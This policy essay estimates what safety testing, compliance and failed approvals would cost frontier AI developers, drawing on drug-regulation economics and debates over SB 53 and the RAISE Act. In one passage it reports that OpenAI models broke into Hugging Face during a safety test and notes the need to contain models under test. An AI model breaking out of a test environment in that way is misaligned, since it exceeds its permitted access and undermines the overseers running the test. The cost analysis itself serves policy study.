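OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, 10,000 times as much as for GPT-2. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He concluded that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much. Frontier rules would therefore apply only to the largest technology companies and their partners, and compliance would be a small fraction of their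 development costs.

Spending has risen since then but remains far below that level. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of frontier training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects one to three billion per model for late 2027, relying partly on a consultancy's figures. A cluster of 100,000 chips requires three to five billion dollars of capital. Epoch AI's *How Much Does It Cost to Train Frontier AI Models?* predicts that only the best-funded organisations will be able to train frontier models if costs keep growing.

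Although frontier models are getting more expensive to train, reaching any fixed level of ability is getting cheaper. *Certified Safe* (2024) estimated that a model at the compute threshold then cost more than $150 million to train, and projected that it would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If that is even roughly right, the cost of compute keeps newcomers from training frontier models, but not from matching the frontier models of a few years earlier. A rule with a fixed compute threshold would then cover developers who spend $1 million on training, and a $200,000 test would add a fifth to that cost. Revenue thresholds, like those in the American state laws, would spare many of these developers the heavier duties.

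Belfield recognised that his argument depends on frontier training staying expensive. He wrote that it would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let developers manage without a giant cluster. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers requiring developers to present a structured argument that a system is safe. It concludes that the developers concerned can absorb the cost, but leaves open whether frontier development will remain so demanding.

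A testing fee can keep a company out even when it is small relative to the cost of training. The newcomer in the earlier example expected $50 million of profit on a $1 billion run, so a fee of 6 per cent of the training cost, or $60 million, would have left it with a loss. A fee of 0.1 per cent, or $1 million, would deter only a company that expected to make less than $1 million on a billion-dollar project, and nobody can forecast the revenue of an unbuilt model that closely. The defenders' argument therefore holds if testing really is that cheap.

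### How the estimates were made

During the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with what it considered the most demanding draft, Article 28b of the European Parliament's text. The article would have required testing with independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07 per cent of total investment for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 1.34 per cent for one trained with 10^24.

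For the smaller model, The Future Society assumed that a developer would put five extra people on internal tests for three months, which would cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day for ten days in each month of testing, plus €30,000 in fixed fees, and the developer would assign the equivalent of one and a half of its own staff to help them. Documentation and quality management would add a flat €360,000. The larger model would need more than five months of internal testing and three months for each outside assessment, bringing its total to about €1.4 million.

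The Future Society also budgeted for failed assessments. It gave the smaller model a 10 per cent chance of failing its first outside assessment and the larger one a 90 per cent chance, and assumed that every model would pass at the second attempt. The expected cost for the larger model therefore covers 1.9 assessments. This includes the fees for retesting, but not the developer's losses during the delay or the possibility that it never finds a fix.

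Two other assumptions matter for competition. The five extra staff were in addition to the red-teaming that affected companies already did, so a newcomer without a red team would have to pay for both. The percentages are also small partly because The Future Society divided by a total investment of €457 million for GPT-4, which included the full purchase price of about 25,000 chips at $12,500 each. It used the full price because it saw developers as limited by how much capital they can raise. That is a reasonable way to think about entry, since a newcomer has to raise the money before it earns anything. But the calculation left out the chips' remaining value, even though a developer can use them for its next model or to serve customers.

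Wilson used much lower training costs, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini. She estimated that a high-quality set of evaluations would cost around $235,000, or 0.3 per cent of GPT-4's training cost and 0.12 per cent of Gemini's. She gave no breakdown of the $235,000 and called the calculation "back-of-the-napkin math". At The Future Society's daily rate, it would pay for 78 days of expert time, with nothing left for computing or a human uplift trial.

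Wilson's conclusion would hold even if her training cost figures were off. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cost estimates are about twice as high, on average, when chips are priced at cloud rental rates rather than by the depreciation of owned hardware. Halving her training costs would raise the shares to only about 0.6 and 0.25 per cent.

The percentages vary much more if we combine the two sets of estimates. The Future Society's compliance cost for GPT-4, about €1 million, is roughly 1.4 per cent of Wilson's training cost. Wilson's $235,000 is about 0.05 per cent of The Future Society's total investment. The percentage for the same model therefore varies thirtyfold, although both sources agree that testing is cheap.

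The most widely debated estimate comes from Scott Alexander's November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The post asks whether laws such as SB 53 could make the United States lose its lead in AI, not whether they keep out start-ups. Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test publicly available models, at $5 million and $15 million. He raised the total to $25 million because a company would pay higher salaries, then compared it with a projected $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of training.

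Alexander then asked some people who worked at AI companies whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested an overall figure of 1 per cent of training costs. He added "maybe another 1%" for the outside audits and chip-location checks he expected to be demanded next. Illinois has already adopted an audit requirement, which a California State Senate press release describes as the first in the country.

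### Small shares of very large runs

Alexander gave no source for his figure of $25 billion to $75 billion, which is far above the $1 billion to $3 billion per model that *Sovereign by necessity?* projects for late 2027. He may have included data centre construction. His $25 million would be 2.5 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion run, not counting delay or complexity.

Alexander's fuller estimate puts the true cost at ten times the direct cost, and also at 1 per cent of the cost of training. The two figures agree at the training costs he used, but may not for a cheaper run. If the company staff were judging the percentage directly, they might still say 1 per cent for a $1 billion run. If they meant that the true cost is ten times the direct one, it would be $250 million, a quarter of the cost of that run.

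The table divides each testing estimate by each of three training costs. The lowest training cost comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which estimated that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff. The table keeps each testing estimate the same across the three training costs, although actual testing costs would probably vary somewhat with the size of the developer.

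| Testing estimate | Share of a $70 million run | Share of a $1 billion run | Share of a $25 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson: $235,000 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| The Future Society, for 10^26 FLOP: about $1.5 million | 2% | 0.15% | 0.006% |
| Alexander, direct cost: $25 million | 36% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Alexander, ten times the direct cost: $250 million | Over 350% | 25% | 1% |

The newcomer in the earlier example would still enter under the first three estimates, but not under the last. The last is also the least plausible figure for a newcomer, because it assumes that a company spending $1 billion would face all the internal friction of one planning a $25 billion run. The left-hand column is more worrying for a small developer. A company that had reached the American compute threshold on a $70 million budget could easily afford Wilson's tests, but it would struggle to match the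 combined budgets of METR and Apollo.

The estimates from 2023 and 2024 are also out of date. The EU replaced Parliament's draft article with the systemic-risk duties now in force. When The Future Society made its calculation, it counted no private-sector model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so its figures for that scale were projections. Wilson expected testing to become cheaper relative to training as training costs approached $1 billion by 2027. Training has become more expensive, but so have some tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that benchmarks that can accurately measure hacking ability are becoming prohibitively expensive because larger tests use so much more compute.

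Safety testing now carries risks of its own. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety test. A realistic testing budget therefore has to include the cost of containing the model during tests, which neither Wilson nor The Future Society listed.

Even a critic of the laws has estimated a fairly low cost for the paperwork. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with a version of the RAISE Act that still included regular outside audits. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year figure comes to $562,000.

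Language models are a weak source for such numbers. Rinehart took the wide spread in their answers as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, which also published his article, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". For one Californian regulation on risk assessments, officials estimated 120 hours of work in the first year, while two of the three models produced estimates of 400 to 580. But even if the true cost were five times Rinehart's highest figure, it would be under $3 million, or less than 0.3 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion run.

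### Can a company keep compliance separate?

Rohit Krishnan objected that budgets are the wrong thing to measure. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argued that Alexander's 1 or 2 per cent would be right only if a company could keep its safety compliance strictly separate from its other work, which he thinks no organisation can do. New requirements create "coordination friction", which slows down people who have nothing to do with testing. For example, an engineer who wants to change a model late in development may have to wait while colleagues repeat an evaluation and lawyers check whether a published report is still accurate, and little of that delay appears in the evaluation budget.

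Krishnan's example was Facebook, where he said about 2,000 of 80,000 employees worked in the legal department. That is 2.5 per cent of the staff, but he believed the department slowed the business by far more than 2.5 per cent. He also worried that compliance work would put off some of the talented young researchers AI companies want to hire. He did not treat all of this as waste, since Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay.

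Krishnan used Facebook's legal department to illustrate his point, but he didn't estimate how much it slows the company down. A legal department also handles contracts, patents and lawsuits, so much of its work is unlike anything a testing law would require. He later said he had "triangulated" the figure of 2,000, which probably included people who weren't lawyers.

Alexander replied in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that he had already counted this friction. He had put the direct cost of testing at about 0.1 per cent of training costs, then multiplied it by ten because company staff mentioned complexity, personnel and delay. Adding more for coordination, he argued, would count the same cost twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a structural limit on how fast an organisation can move. But he was "quite happy" to accept 1 to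 2 per cent as an insider's view of the extra cost.

Alexander is right about the double counting, since nine tenths of his 1 per cent is an allowance for the things Krishnan described. But the allowance is weak evidence, because it rests on the impressions of an unstated number of unnamed people who were talking about fairly light laws. Krishnan is right that a rule can cost little money and still slow a company down. A company facing a 1 per cent tax on a year-long project can pay it and finish on time. If it must instead wait four weeks for test results before releasing the model, it loses about 8 per cent of the year, and a larger budget may not bring the release date forward.

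Supporters of regulation worry about lost time too. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the New York Assembly, described a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses market share to a rival that spends three. He used the example to argue for a common minimum. If both companies must do the same tests, neither can get ahead by skipping them, so each should lose fewer sales than if it tested alone. A common minimum doesn't protect them from competitors outside the law's reach, which was Krishnan's concern.

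Alexander and Krishnan were arguing about the United States and China, so their exchange doesn't settle the effect on newcomers. If coordination is the main problem, it should be worst for companies with thousands of employees, and a small start-up might even gain on them. But one reader pointed out in the same comments that the leading companies, except perhaps xAI, already do nearly everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. A newcomer that had planned to skip that work would face the full delay, possibly without income from an older model, whereas the leading companies already include the work in their schedules.

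## The case that failing a test matters more than paying for it

A developer has to pay for a safety test, and a bad result may then stop it from selling the model. The estimates so far have mostly counted the first cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned both when he replied to critics of President Biden's 2023 executive order.

Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* says that the order requires developers to report their largest training runs and the safety precautions they take, after which you "can do what you want". Some critics thought the order would strangle American AI. Mowshowitz replied that the reports would cost little compared with the computing for such runs, and asked whether anyone could point to a hard part. He did not offer the same reassurance about tests with a pass mark, which he expected any reasonable set of rules to include eventually, and he told one critic that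 developers would have to pass any test the rules required them to pass.

Mowshowitz wants strict rules for the most capable models, so he was not complaining. But his replies imply that a rule can stop a company, as the critics say, even if the defenders are right about the price of testing.

### Putting a price on failure

The expected burden of a testing rule, B, is

B = F + q × L,

where F is the bill for the tests, q is the chance that the model fails, and L is what the developer loses if it does. Suppose that the tests cost $5 million and that a failure means writing off a $500 million training run. The risk of failing then costs more on average than the tests do once q exceeds 5/500, or 1 per cent. If the developer can instead repair the model for $50 million and release it, the break-even chance is 10 per cent.

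| Chance of failing | Expected burden if the developer loses the $500 million run | Expected burden if repairs cost $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $5.5 million |
| 5% | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| 20% | $105 million | $15 million |

The published estimates of compliance costs give little information about L. The Future Society counted only the price of a retest. If each failure had also required $50 million of repairs, the expected cost for the larger model, which the group gave a 90 per cent chance of failing, would have risen from about $1.5 million to more than $45 million.

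A pass mark also means that an incumbent could benefit from a cheap test because it might keep rivals out. In the earlier example, a newcomer expected to make $50 million on a $1 billion run, so no fee below $50 million would keep it out. Now suppose the test costs $5 million but a model that fails earns nothing. The newcomer would lose $1.05 billion of revenue by failing, so it would stay out if it thought the chance of failing was above 4.3 per cent. An incumbent whose own model had already passed would then keep the market to itself. If failure meant only $50 million of repairs, the newcomer would enter unless it thought the chance of failing was above 90 per cent.

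But L is easy to overstate. Once training is finished, a developer can't recover what it spent, whatever the test shows, so its loss is the income it would have earned from the model. That could be far more than $500 million or almost nothing. The formula should also leave out losses that the rule didn't cause. Some developers would hold back a dangerous model anyway, and a developer that released one might face lawsuits that cost more than the delay.

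L depends most on the legal consequences of a bad result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes two ways for a government to use the safety arguments that developers submit. It can collect them to learn from them, with no power to restrict a release, or it can refuse a licence when the argument is too weak. The tests might cost the same in both systems, but only the second can directly turn a failure into the loss of a model.

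Under California's SB 53, a developer that releases a model its own framework says it will hold back risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer may also lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the penalty is much smaller than the loss from holding back a $500 million model. The argument that failing a test matters more than paying for it therefore applies mainly to rules that require approval before release, which the American laws might become.

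### Failed candidates in drug development

Drug companies have worked under an approval rule for decades, and their spending shows how far the cost of failures can outweigh all other costs. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the cost of each step for drugs developed between 2000 and 2018. A drug first goes through laboratory and animal work, then three phases of trials in people, which grow from an average of 51 patients per trial to 630. The company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

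| Step | Average direct cost | Share of drugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 trials | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 trials | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 trials | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

Multiplying the percentages gives an overall success rate of 8.5 per cent. A company therefore needs about twelve candidates for each drug it eventually sells, and the $11.8 million of early work becomes $139 million per approved drug. The average direct cost of one drug, including some studies after approval, was $172.7 million. Adding the failed candidates tripled that to $515.8 million. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of waiting, at 11 per cent a year, brought the total to $879.3 million, so waiting added slightly more than failures did.

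Two older and more widely quoted estimates are harder to interpret. Wouters and colleagues studied 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* gives their average cost as $374.1 million before failures and the cost of capital, and $1.6 billion after both. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* gives the second figure as $1.34 billion. Either total is roughly four times the direct cost, but part of the increase is the cost of capital, which reflects waiting rather than failure. DiMasi and colleagues put the cost of 106 drugs at $1.5 billion each, or $2.8 billion with the cost of capital. Both figures include failed candidates, so the difference is entirely the cost of capital.

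*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) separates the direct cost of development from the cost of failure for 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million. Including the cost of capital raised it to $193 million, and then including discontinued products raised it to $708 million. The averages are higher because a few drugs were extremely expensive, but including discontinued products more than doubled the average cost too.

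The figures for spending on failed drugs are partly estimates in all these studies. According to *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, which reuses the Wouters data, the researchers took spending on each successful drug from reports to investors, then used typical success rates to estimate what the company had lost on drugs that failed. Failures are expensive in all the estimates, but the estimates can't show which companies bore the cost.

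The same arithmetic gives smaller but still large numbers for AI. If a training run costs $500 million, testing costs $5 million and one model in ten fails beyond repair, the cost per released model is $505 million divided by 0.9, or $561 million. The failures add $56 million, eleven times the cost of the tests. At the drug industry's success rate, the revenue from each released model would have to cover almost twelve runs and their tests, at a total of $5.9 billion.

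Nobody has shown that AI models would fail that often, and drugs fail for different reasons. Of 100 candidates that start laboratory tests, about ten reach the FDA, which turns down one. Companies drop the other 90 earlier. The approval rule must cause some of those decisions, since a company won't apply with evidence it knows is too weak, but many of the drugs don't work. A model that fails a test of hacking ability does so because it is too good at hacking, and its developer could probably have sold it.

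An AI model that fails a test is also more practical to repair than a toxic molecule. The developer can retrain the model to refuse certain requests, or check what users ask before it answers, and then sell it. Most failures of closed models therefore belong nearer to the right-hand column of the first table.

A developer can also reduce L by testing early, as drug companies do when they drop a candidate before the expensive trials. *Certified Safe* sets out an approval system for AI in which the regulator authorises a run before it starts, agrees the requirements during the run, and checks the model's abilities at intervals. A developer that found an insoluble problem a tenth of the way through a $500 million run would have spent only $50 million. But some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, so a model could pass an early check and still fail later.

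### Do newcomers fail more often?

An approval rule would hurt newcomers more even if every developer had the same chance of failing. A 10 per cent chance of losing $500 million costs $50 million on average, which a company that trains many models can treat as a regular expense. For a start-up with one model, the same failure rate means a 10 per cent chance of going out of business. Its investors may accept that risk if they own shares in twenty other companies, but its lenders and customers have less reason to.

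Newcomers may also fail more often, or wait longer for an answer, even if the regulator treats everyone fairly. Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited the 2014 book that set a strict standard for proving capture, had reached this result a decade earlier in a mathematical model of drug approval. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, imagined companies with equal political influence and products of equal quality. The regulator watches the harm that a new drug does in trials, X, accumulate over time t:

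X(t) = μt + σz(t).

Here μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random variation that hides it. The longer the regulator waits, the more accurately it can estimate μ. An approval is hard to take back, and a bad one would damage the regulator's reputation, so the regulator should keep waiting even after the benefits seem to exceed the risks. It should approve the drug only when more evidence is no longer worth the delay.

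A regulator knows more about a company that has applied many times, so it has less to learn and can decide sooner. In the model, such companies can expect approval to be quicker and more likely even if their safety record is worse than the industry average, because the regulator can judge a company with known weaknesses faster than one it knows little about. The first product for a given disease also gets a faster decision than later ones, even better ones, because patients with no treatment press the regulator hardest.

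Real approvals fit this pattern. Carpenter cites Mary Olson's study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, which found that reviews were shorter for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. A 1995 report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, likewise found that frequent applicants waited less. Carpenter argued that an honest regulator who learns from experience would produce the same figures, so they can't prove that big companies had captured the FDA. Whatever the cause, newcomers were still at a disadvantage.

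*Certified Safe* predicts that frequent applicants will have the same advantage in AI, with faster approvals and less to prove. It argues that subsidies for new companies and closer help from the regulator would easily solve the problem. But a subsidy would cover F without reducing q × L, unless the government also compensated companies for models it refused to approve. Closer help is the better remedy because a newcomer that learns early what the regulator wants is less likely to fail and loses less if it does.

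Approval can also get faster. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved more drugs. But 11 months is a very long time in AI, and Carpenter observed that a delay an established company can absorb may cripple a start-up with a single product.

Newcomers have one advantage in safety testing because their models are usually weaker. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives a sample safety argument of the kind researchers call an "inability argument", in which the developer shows that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, for instance because it does badly on tests of weapons knowledge. A newcomer whose model is a year behind the leaders may be able to make this argument truthfully and pass without elaborate safeguards.

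Companies at the frontier are the first to lose the argument that their models lack dangerous abilities. They then have to show that their safeguards work or that the model won't use those abilities, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more capable systems. On this account, incumbents face the hardest tests, at least until a newcomer's models improve. The newcomer then has to make the same case with a smaller safety staff and less experience of the regulator, though it may be able to copy safeguards that the leaders have published. Its risk of failing a test is therefore comparatively low while it stays a year behind the leaders, and rises if it tries to catch up.

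Evidence from the drug industry doesn't support a simple rule that smaller companies fail more. DiMasi compared the 50 largest drug companies, and Fierce Biotech's *Approval success rates higher for smaller firms among top 50 pharmaceutical companies* reports that the top ten had lower success rates in clinical trials than the other 40. However, the top ten dropped more of their failures early, which saved them the expensive later trials. Companies in the bottom half of the top 50 are not start-ups, so the comparison is better evidence of how large companies limit their losses than of how newcomers perform.

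### Justified fails and false fails

Failing a test is a loss to the developer whether or not the model is dangerous. For everyone else, it matters whether the test correctly stopped a model that was too dangerous to release or wrongly held back a safe one.

A failed safety test is an objectionable barrier to entry only when it is a false fail, meaning that the model was harmless. Suppose a model would earn its developer $500 million but had a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion, and most of it would fall on strangers, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the disaster. Stopping the model removes a competitor, and the test would count as a barrier under Bain's definition, but the public is better off. If the same test stopped a harmless model, the public would lose the competition and the product without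 being any safer.

When dangerous models are rare, most of the models that fail even a good test can be safe. If 2 models in 100 are too dangerous to release, a test that catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones will stop, on average, 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the failures are false. If 30 models in 100 were dangerous, the same test would stop 27 of them and 3.5 safe ones, and only about one failure in nine would be false. As models become more capable, the dangerous share could rise, and fewer of the same test's failures would then be false.

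The error rate also depends on how much proof the regulator demands. The sample safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* assumes a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, and it sets the highest acceptable chance of causing a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths at one in ten million a year. No developer could prove such a low risk by watching the model in use, because being 95 per cent sure would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The developer has to rely on argument and indirect tests, so a safe model may fail because nobody can make the argument well enough.

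*Certified Safe* regards choosing the requirements as perhaps the most serious obstacle to approving AI models. American aviation regulators apply thousands of specific requirements to large aircraft, and they learned which ones to set from decades of flights and accidents. AI regulators have no comparable record, and most AI benchmarks become outdated within a few years. An outdated list of requirements could block safe models while missing a danger that nobody had foreseen.

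Critics of the FDA think regulators lean towards refusal. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that the victims of a harmful drug are identifiable and may appear on television, while patients who die because a good drug was unavailable never learn that it could have saved them. Regulators also tend to correct a bad approval as injuries come to light, but a bad refusal produces no new evidence. The FDA's 88.3 per cent approval rate at the final step doesn't disprove a lean towards refusal, because companies may have abandoned drugs they expected a cautious regulator to reject.

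AI regulators would have the same incentives but could discover some of their mistaken refusals. A rejected model still exists, so the developer can submit it again when better tests are available. A similar model may also be in use elsewhere. If millions of people use that one for two years without serious harm, the refusal begins to look wrong, although two years is weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a century.

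A regulator shouldn't try to eliminate false fails, since the only sure way to do so is to approve everything. Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be to minimise total harm. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug passes. For pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, they found that the best figure was 27.9 per cent, because dying patients lose so much when a good drug fails. By the same reasoning, a regulator should be more cautious about an AI model when a wrong approval could kill thousands of people and a wrong refusal would only delay a slightly better chatbot, and less cautious when the model might speed up cancer research.

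False fails could also affect some companies more than others. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator that knows less about a product than the company does and has to rely partly on experiments the company pays for. When the experiments are short, wrongful refusals are concentrated among smaller companies and wrongful approvals among larger ones, which can experiment more cheaply. When they are long, the pattern reverses. AI tests may count as short, since they take weeks while drug trials take years, but "short" in the model doesn't correspond to a specific number of weeks.

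If that is right, a newcomer whose dangerous model was rightly failed could still have a fair complaint if an incumbent's dangerous model passed. The remedy would be to stop the incumbent's model as well, because approving both would treat the companies equally but endanger the public.

### Tests that an open-weight model cannot pass

Open-weight models are the hardest case because users can retrain them and run them without a filter, which undoes the usual repairs. If a test also counts modified versions of a model, a capable closed model can still pass because of its safeguards, but an open one can pass only by the inability argument, which fails once the model is capable enough without safeguards. Above that level, spending more money or applying more skill to refusals wouldn't help the model pass.

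How low the level is depends on which modifications count. In his replies to the critics, Mowshowitz suggested that the original test should cover light retraining, up to about 1 per cent of the model's original training compute. He would require a new test from anyone who modified the model more heavily and released the result. The sample in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which describes a closed model, leaves a margin for further training with more than 10 per cent of the original compute, and for a year of better prompts and tools.

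For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1 per cent is 10^24 and 10 per cent is 10^25, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the original run cost $500 million, the modifications would cost about $5 million and $50 million. A government could afford either but a lone criminal could not, so a regulator's choice of percentage partly decides which attackers the test should guard against. A higher percentage also means fewer open models pass.

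Under the sample, the developer must make a new safety argument once changes to the model exceed the margin. That is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own computers and knows what has changed. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about a modification, and it can't recall the copies if the new argument fails. Before the release, it therefore has to anticipate the changes other people will make over the following years.

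A developer might try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model, for example by removing advanced virology from the training data. Users would then have nothing to unlock, although they could train the model on the missing material. Filtering the data might work for narrow knowledge about weapons. It would work less well for hacking, because breaking into software takes very similar skills to writing and repairing it.

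Supporters of strict tests think the rule should exclude such models. Mowshowitz wrote that if no open model above some level can pass, then you can't have open models above that level, and that this is the whole point. He would also expect Hugging Face and similar sites not to host models that fail. His view rests on a belief that sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, but even someone with ordinary worries about terrorism might refuse to allow a release that gives thousands of people usable instructions for a pathogen, because it can't be undone.

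Supporters of open models see the rule as a ban on a whole way of doing business. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A university can study how one works internally, and a small company can adapt one without asking permission. Under the rule, all three would have to buy from closed developers. Improving its safety work would not help an open developer recover from a failed test, as it would an ordinary company.

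Both descriptions can be true of the same rule, and knowing whether a failure is justified or false helps to choose between them. If the bare model really would let many people do catastrophic harm, the failure is justified, and preventing that harm means giving up a business model and something the hospital and the university valued. But if the test assumes modifications that hardly anyone could carry out, or measures an ability that leads to little actual harm, the failure is false, and it affects every open developer at once.

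The benefit of withholding a model also depends on what people can already download. If a similar open-weight model from another country is available, holding back the American one prevents little harm, because an attacker can use the foreign model, and the American developer loses the whole market for open models to its competitor. Even a test that measures the model's abilities perfectly may then block its release for almost no benefit. If the model is well ahead of every open alternative, the same test result is a much better reason to keep the weights private. Erick Erickson estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so such a lead might not last long.

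A temporary hold could reduce the harm from both errors. *Certified Safe* proposes different requirements for each kind of release, so a model might fail as an open-weight release and still pass as a service run on the developer's own computers. The developer could sell access while software companies fixed the flaws the model could find, then apply again to release the weights. It would lose time and the customers who needed the weights. A university group with no service to sell would still lose the release it had trained the model for.

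## What testing, disclosure and delay cost compared with training

Estimates of the cost of testing range from Wilson's $235,000 to the $250 million implied by Alexander's tenfold allowance for friction, and company accounts don't show which is more accurate. Epoch AI divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. Testing could fall under any of these, and Epoch couldn't separate even staff costs for Anthropic. Estimating the cost of testing therefore means adding up its parts and assuming some of the prices.

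### The parts of a test bill

The cost of expert red-teaming depends mostly on how many days the experts work. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, twenty specialists working for twenty days cost $1.2 million. They may have more to investigate in a more capable model, but their daily rate is the same whether the training run cost $70 million or $25 billion.

More precise human uplift trials cost more because they need more volunteers. In the earlier example, two groups of 50 people gave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it to 9 points takes 400 volunteers in all, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,300. If each volunteer costs $3,000 in payment, supervision and laboratory time, the three trials cost $300,000, $1.2 million and $3.9 million.

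Engineers have to build automated tests. To test hacking, they may have to build a cyber range, a closed network of practice computers on which a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. Five engineers on $400,000 a year would cost $1 million for six months. The developer also has to budget for keeping the model inside the range. Models soon become too capable for such tests, and SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told the Commerce Department that the benchmarks then popular were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. A developer should therefore expect to pay for new ones regularly.

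The hypothetical budget below uses Rinehart's highest estimate for legal and reporting work. Its audit fee is a guess, because no auditor has yet done any of the yearly audits Illinois will require.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | 20 specialists for 20 days at $3,000 a day | $1.2 million |
| Human uplift trial | 400 volunteers at $3,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Benchmarks and cyber range | Five engineers for six months | $1.0 million |
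| Legal and reporting work | 2,810 hours at $200 an hour | $0.6 million |
| Outside audit | Assumed fee | $1.0 million |
| Total before computing | | $5.0 million |

The budget leaves out the cost of securing the model weights, which could be more than everything in it. But a company that has spent $500 million producing the weights would guard them even without a law. A rule adds much to that cost only if it requires protection against attackers the company had not planned for, such as a foreign intelligence service.

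The other missing item is computing. Agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a long task with software tools, use a great deal of it, and a larger model uses more. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations to read or write one token, while training takes about 6 × N operations for each token of data. If the tests use T tokens and the training data contain D tokens, then

test computing ÷ training computing = 2NT ÷ 6ND = T ÷ 3D.

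The size of the model cancels out when comparing the computing used for testing with that used for training. If a developer set its model 500 tasks, tried each one 20 times under each of 10 set-ups, and used a million tokens per attempt, it would make 100,000 attempts and use 10^11 tokens. For the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP model trained on 33 trillion tokens, these tests would use about 0.1 per cent as much computing as training did.

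Testing probably takes a larger share of the money than of the computation, because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this by assuming that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of full speed in ordinary training, and more slowly in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts. If testing is a third as efficient as training, the tests cost 0.3 per cent of the run. With attempts ten times as long, they would cost 3 per cent. Computing could therefore become the largest part of the bill as developers test models on longer tasks.

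Outside assessors do some of this work at no charge to the developer. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes studying autonomous abilities, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Spent over three years, that would be about $24 million a year, nearly five times Alexander's estimate of its budget. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Its donors pay for its work, and British taxpayers pay for the UK AI Security Institute. The budgets of such bodies, including Alexander's $15 million guess for Apollo Research, are therefore a poor guide to what one developer spends. They also leave out the cost of the developer's own staff, who have to give the assessors access and answer their questions.

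### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for evaluation work, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). That is much more than any of the sums above. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, but the announcement does not support this.

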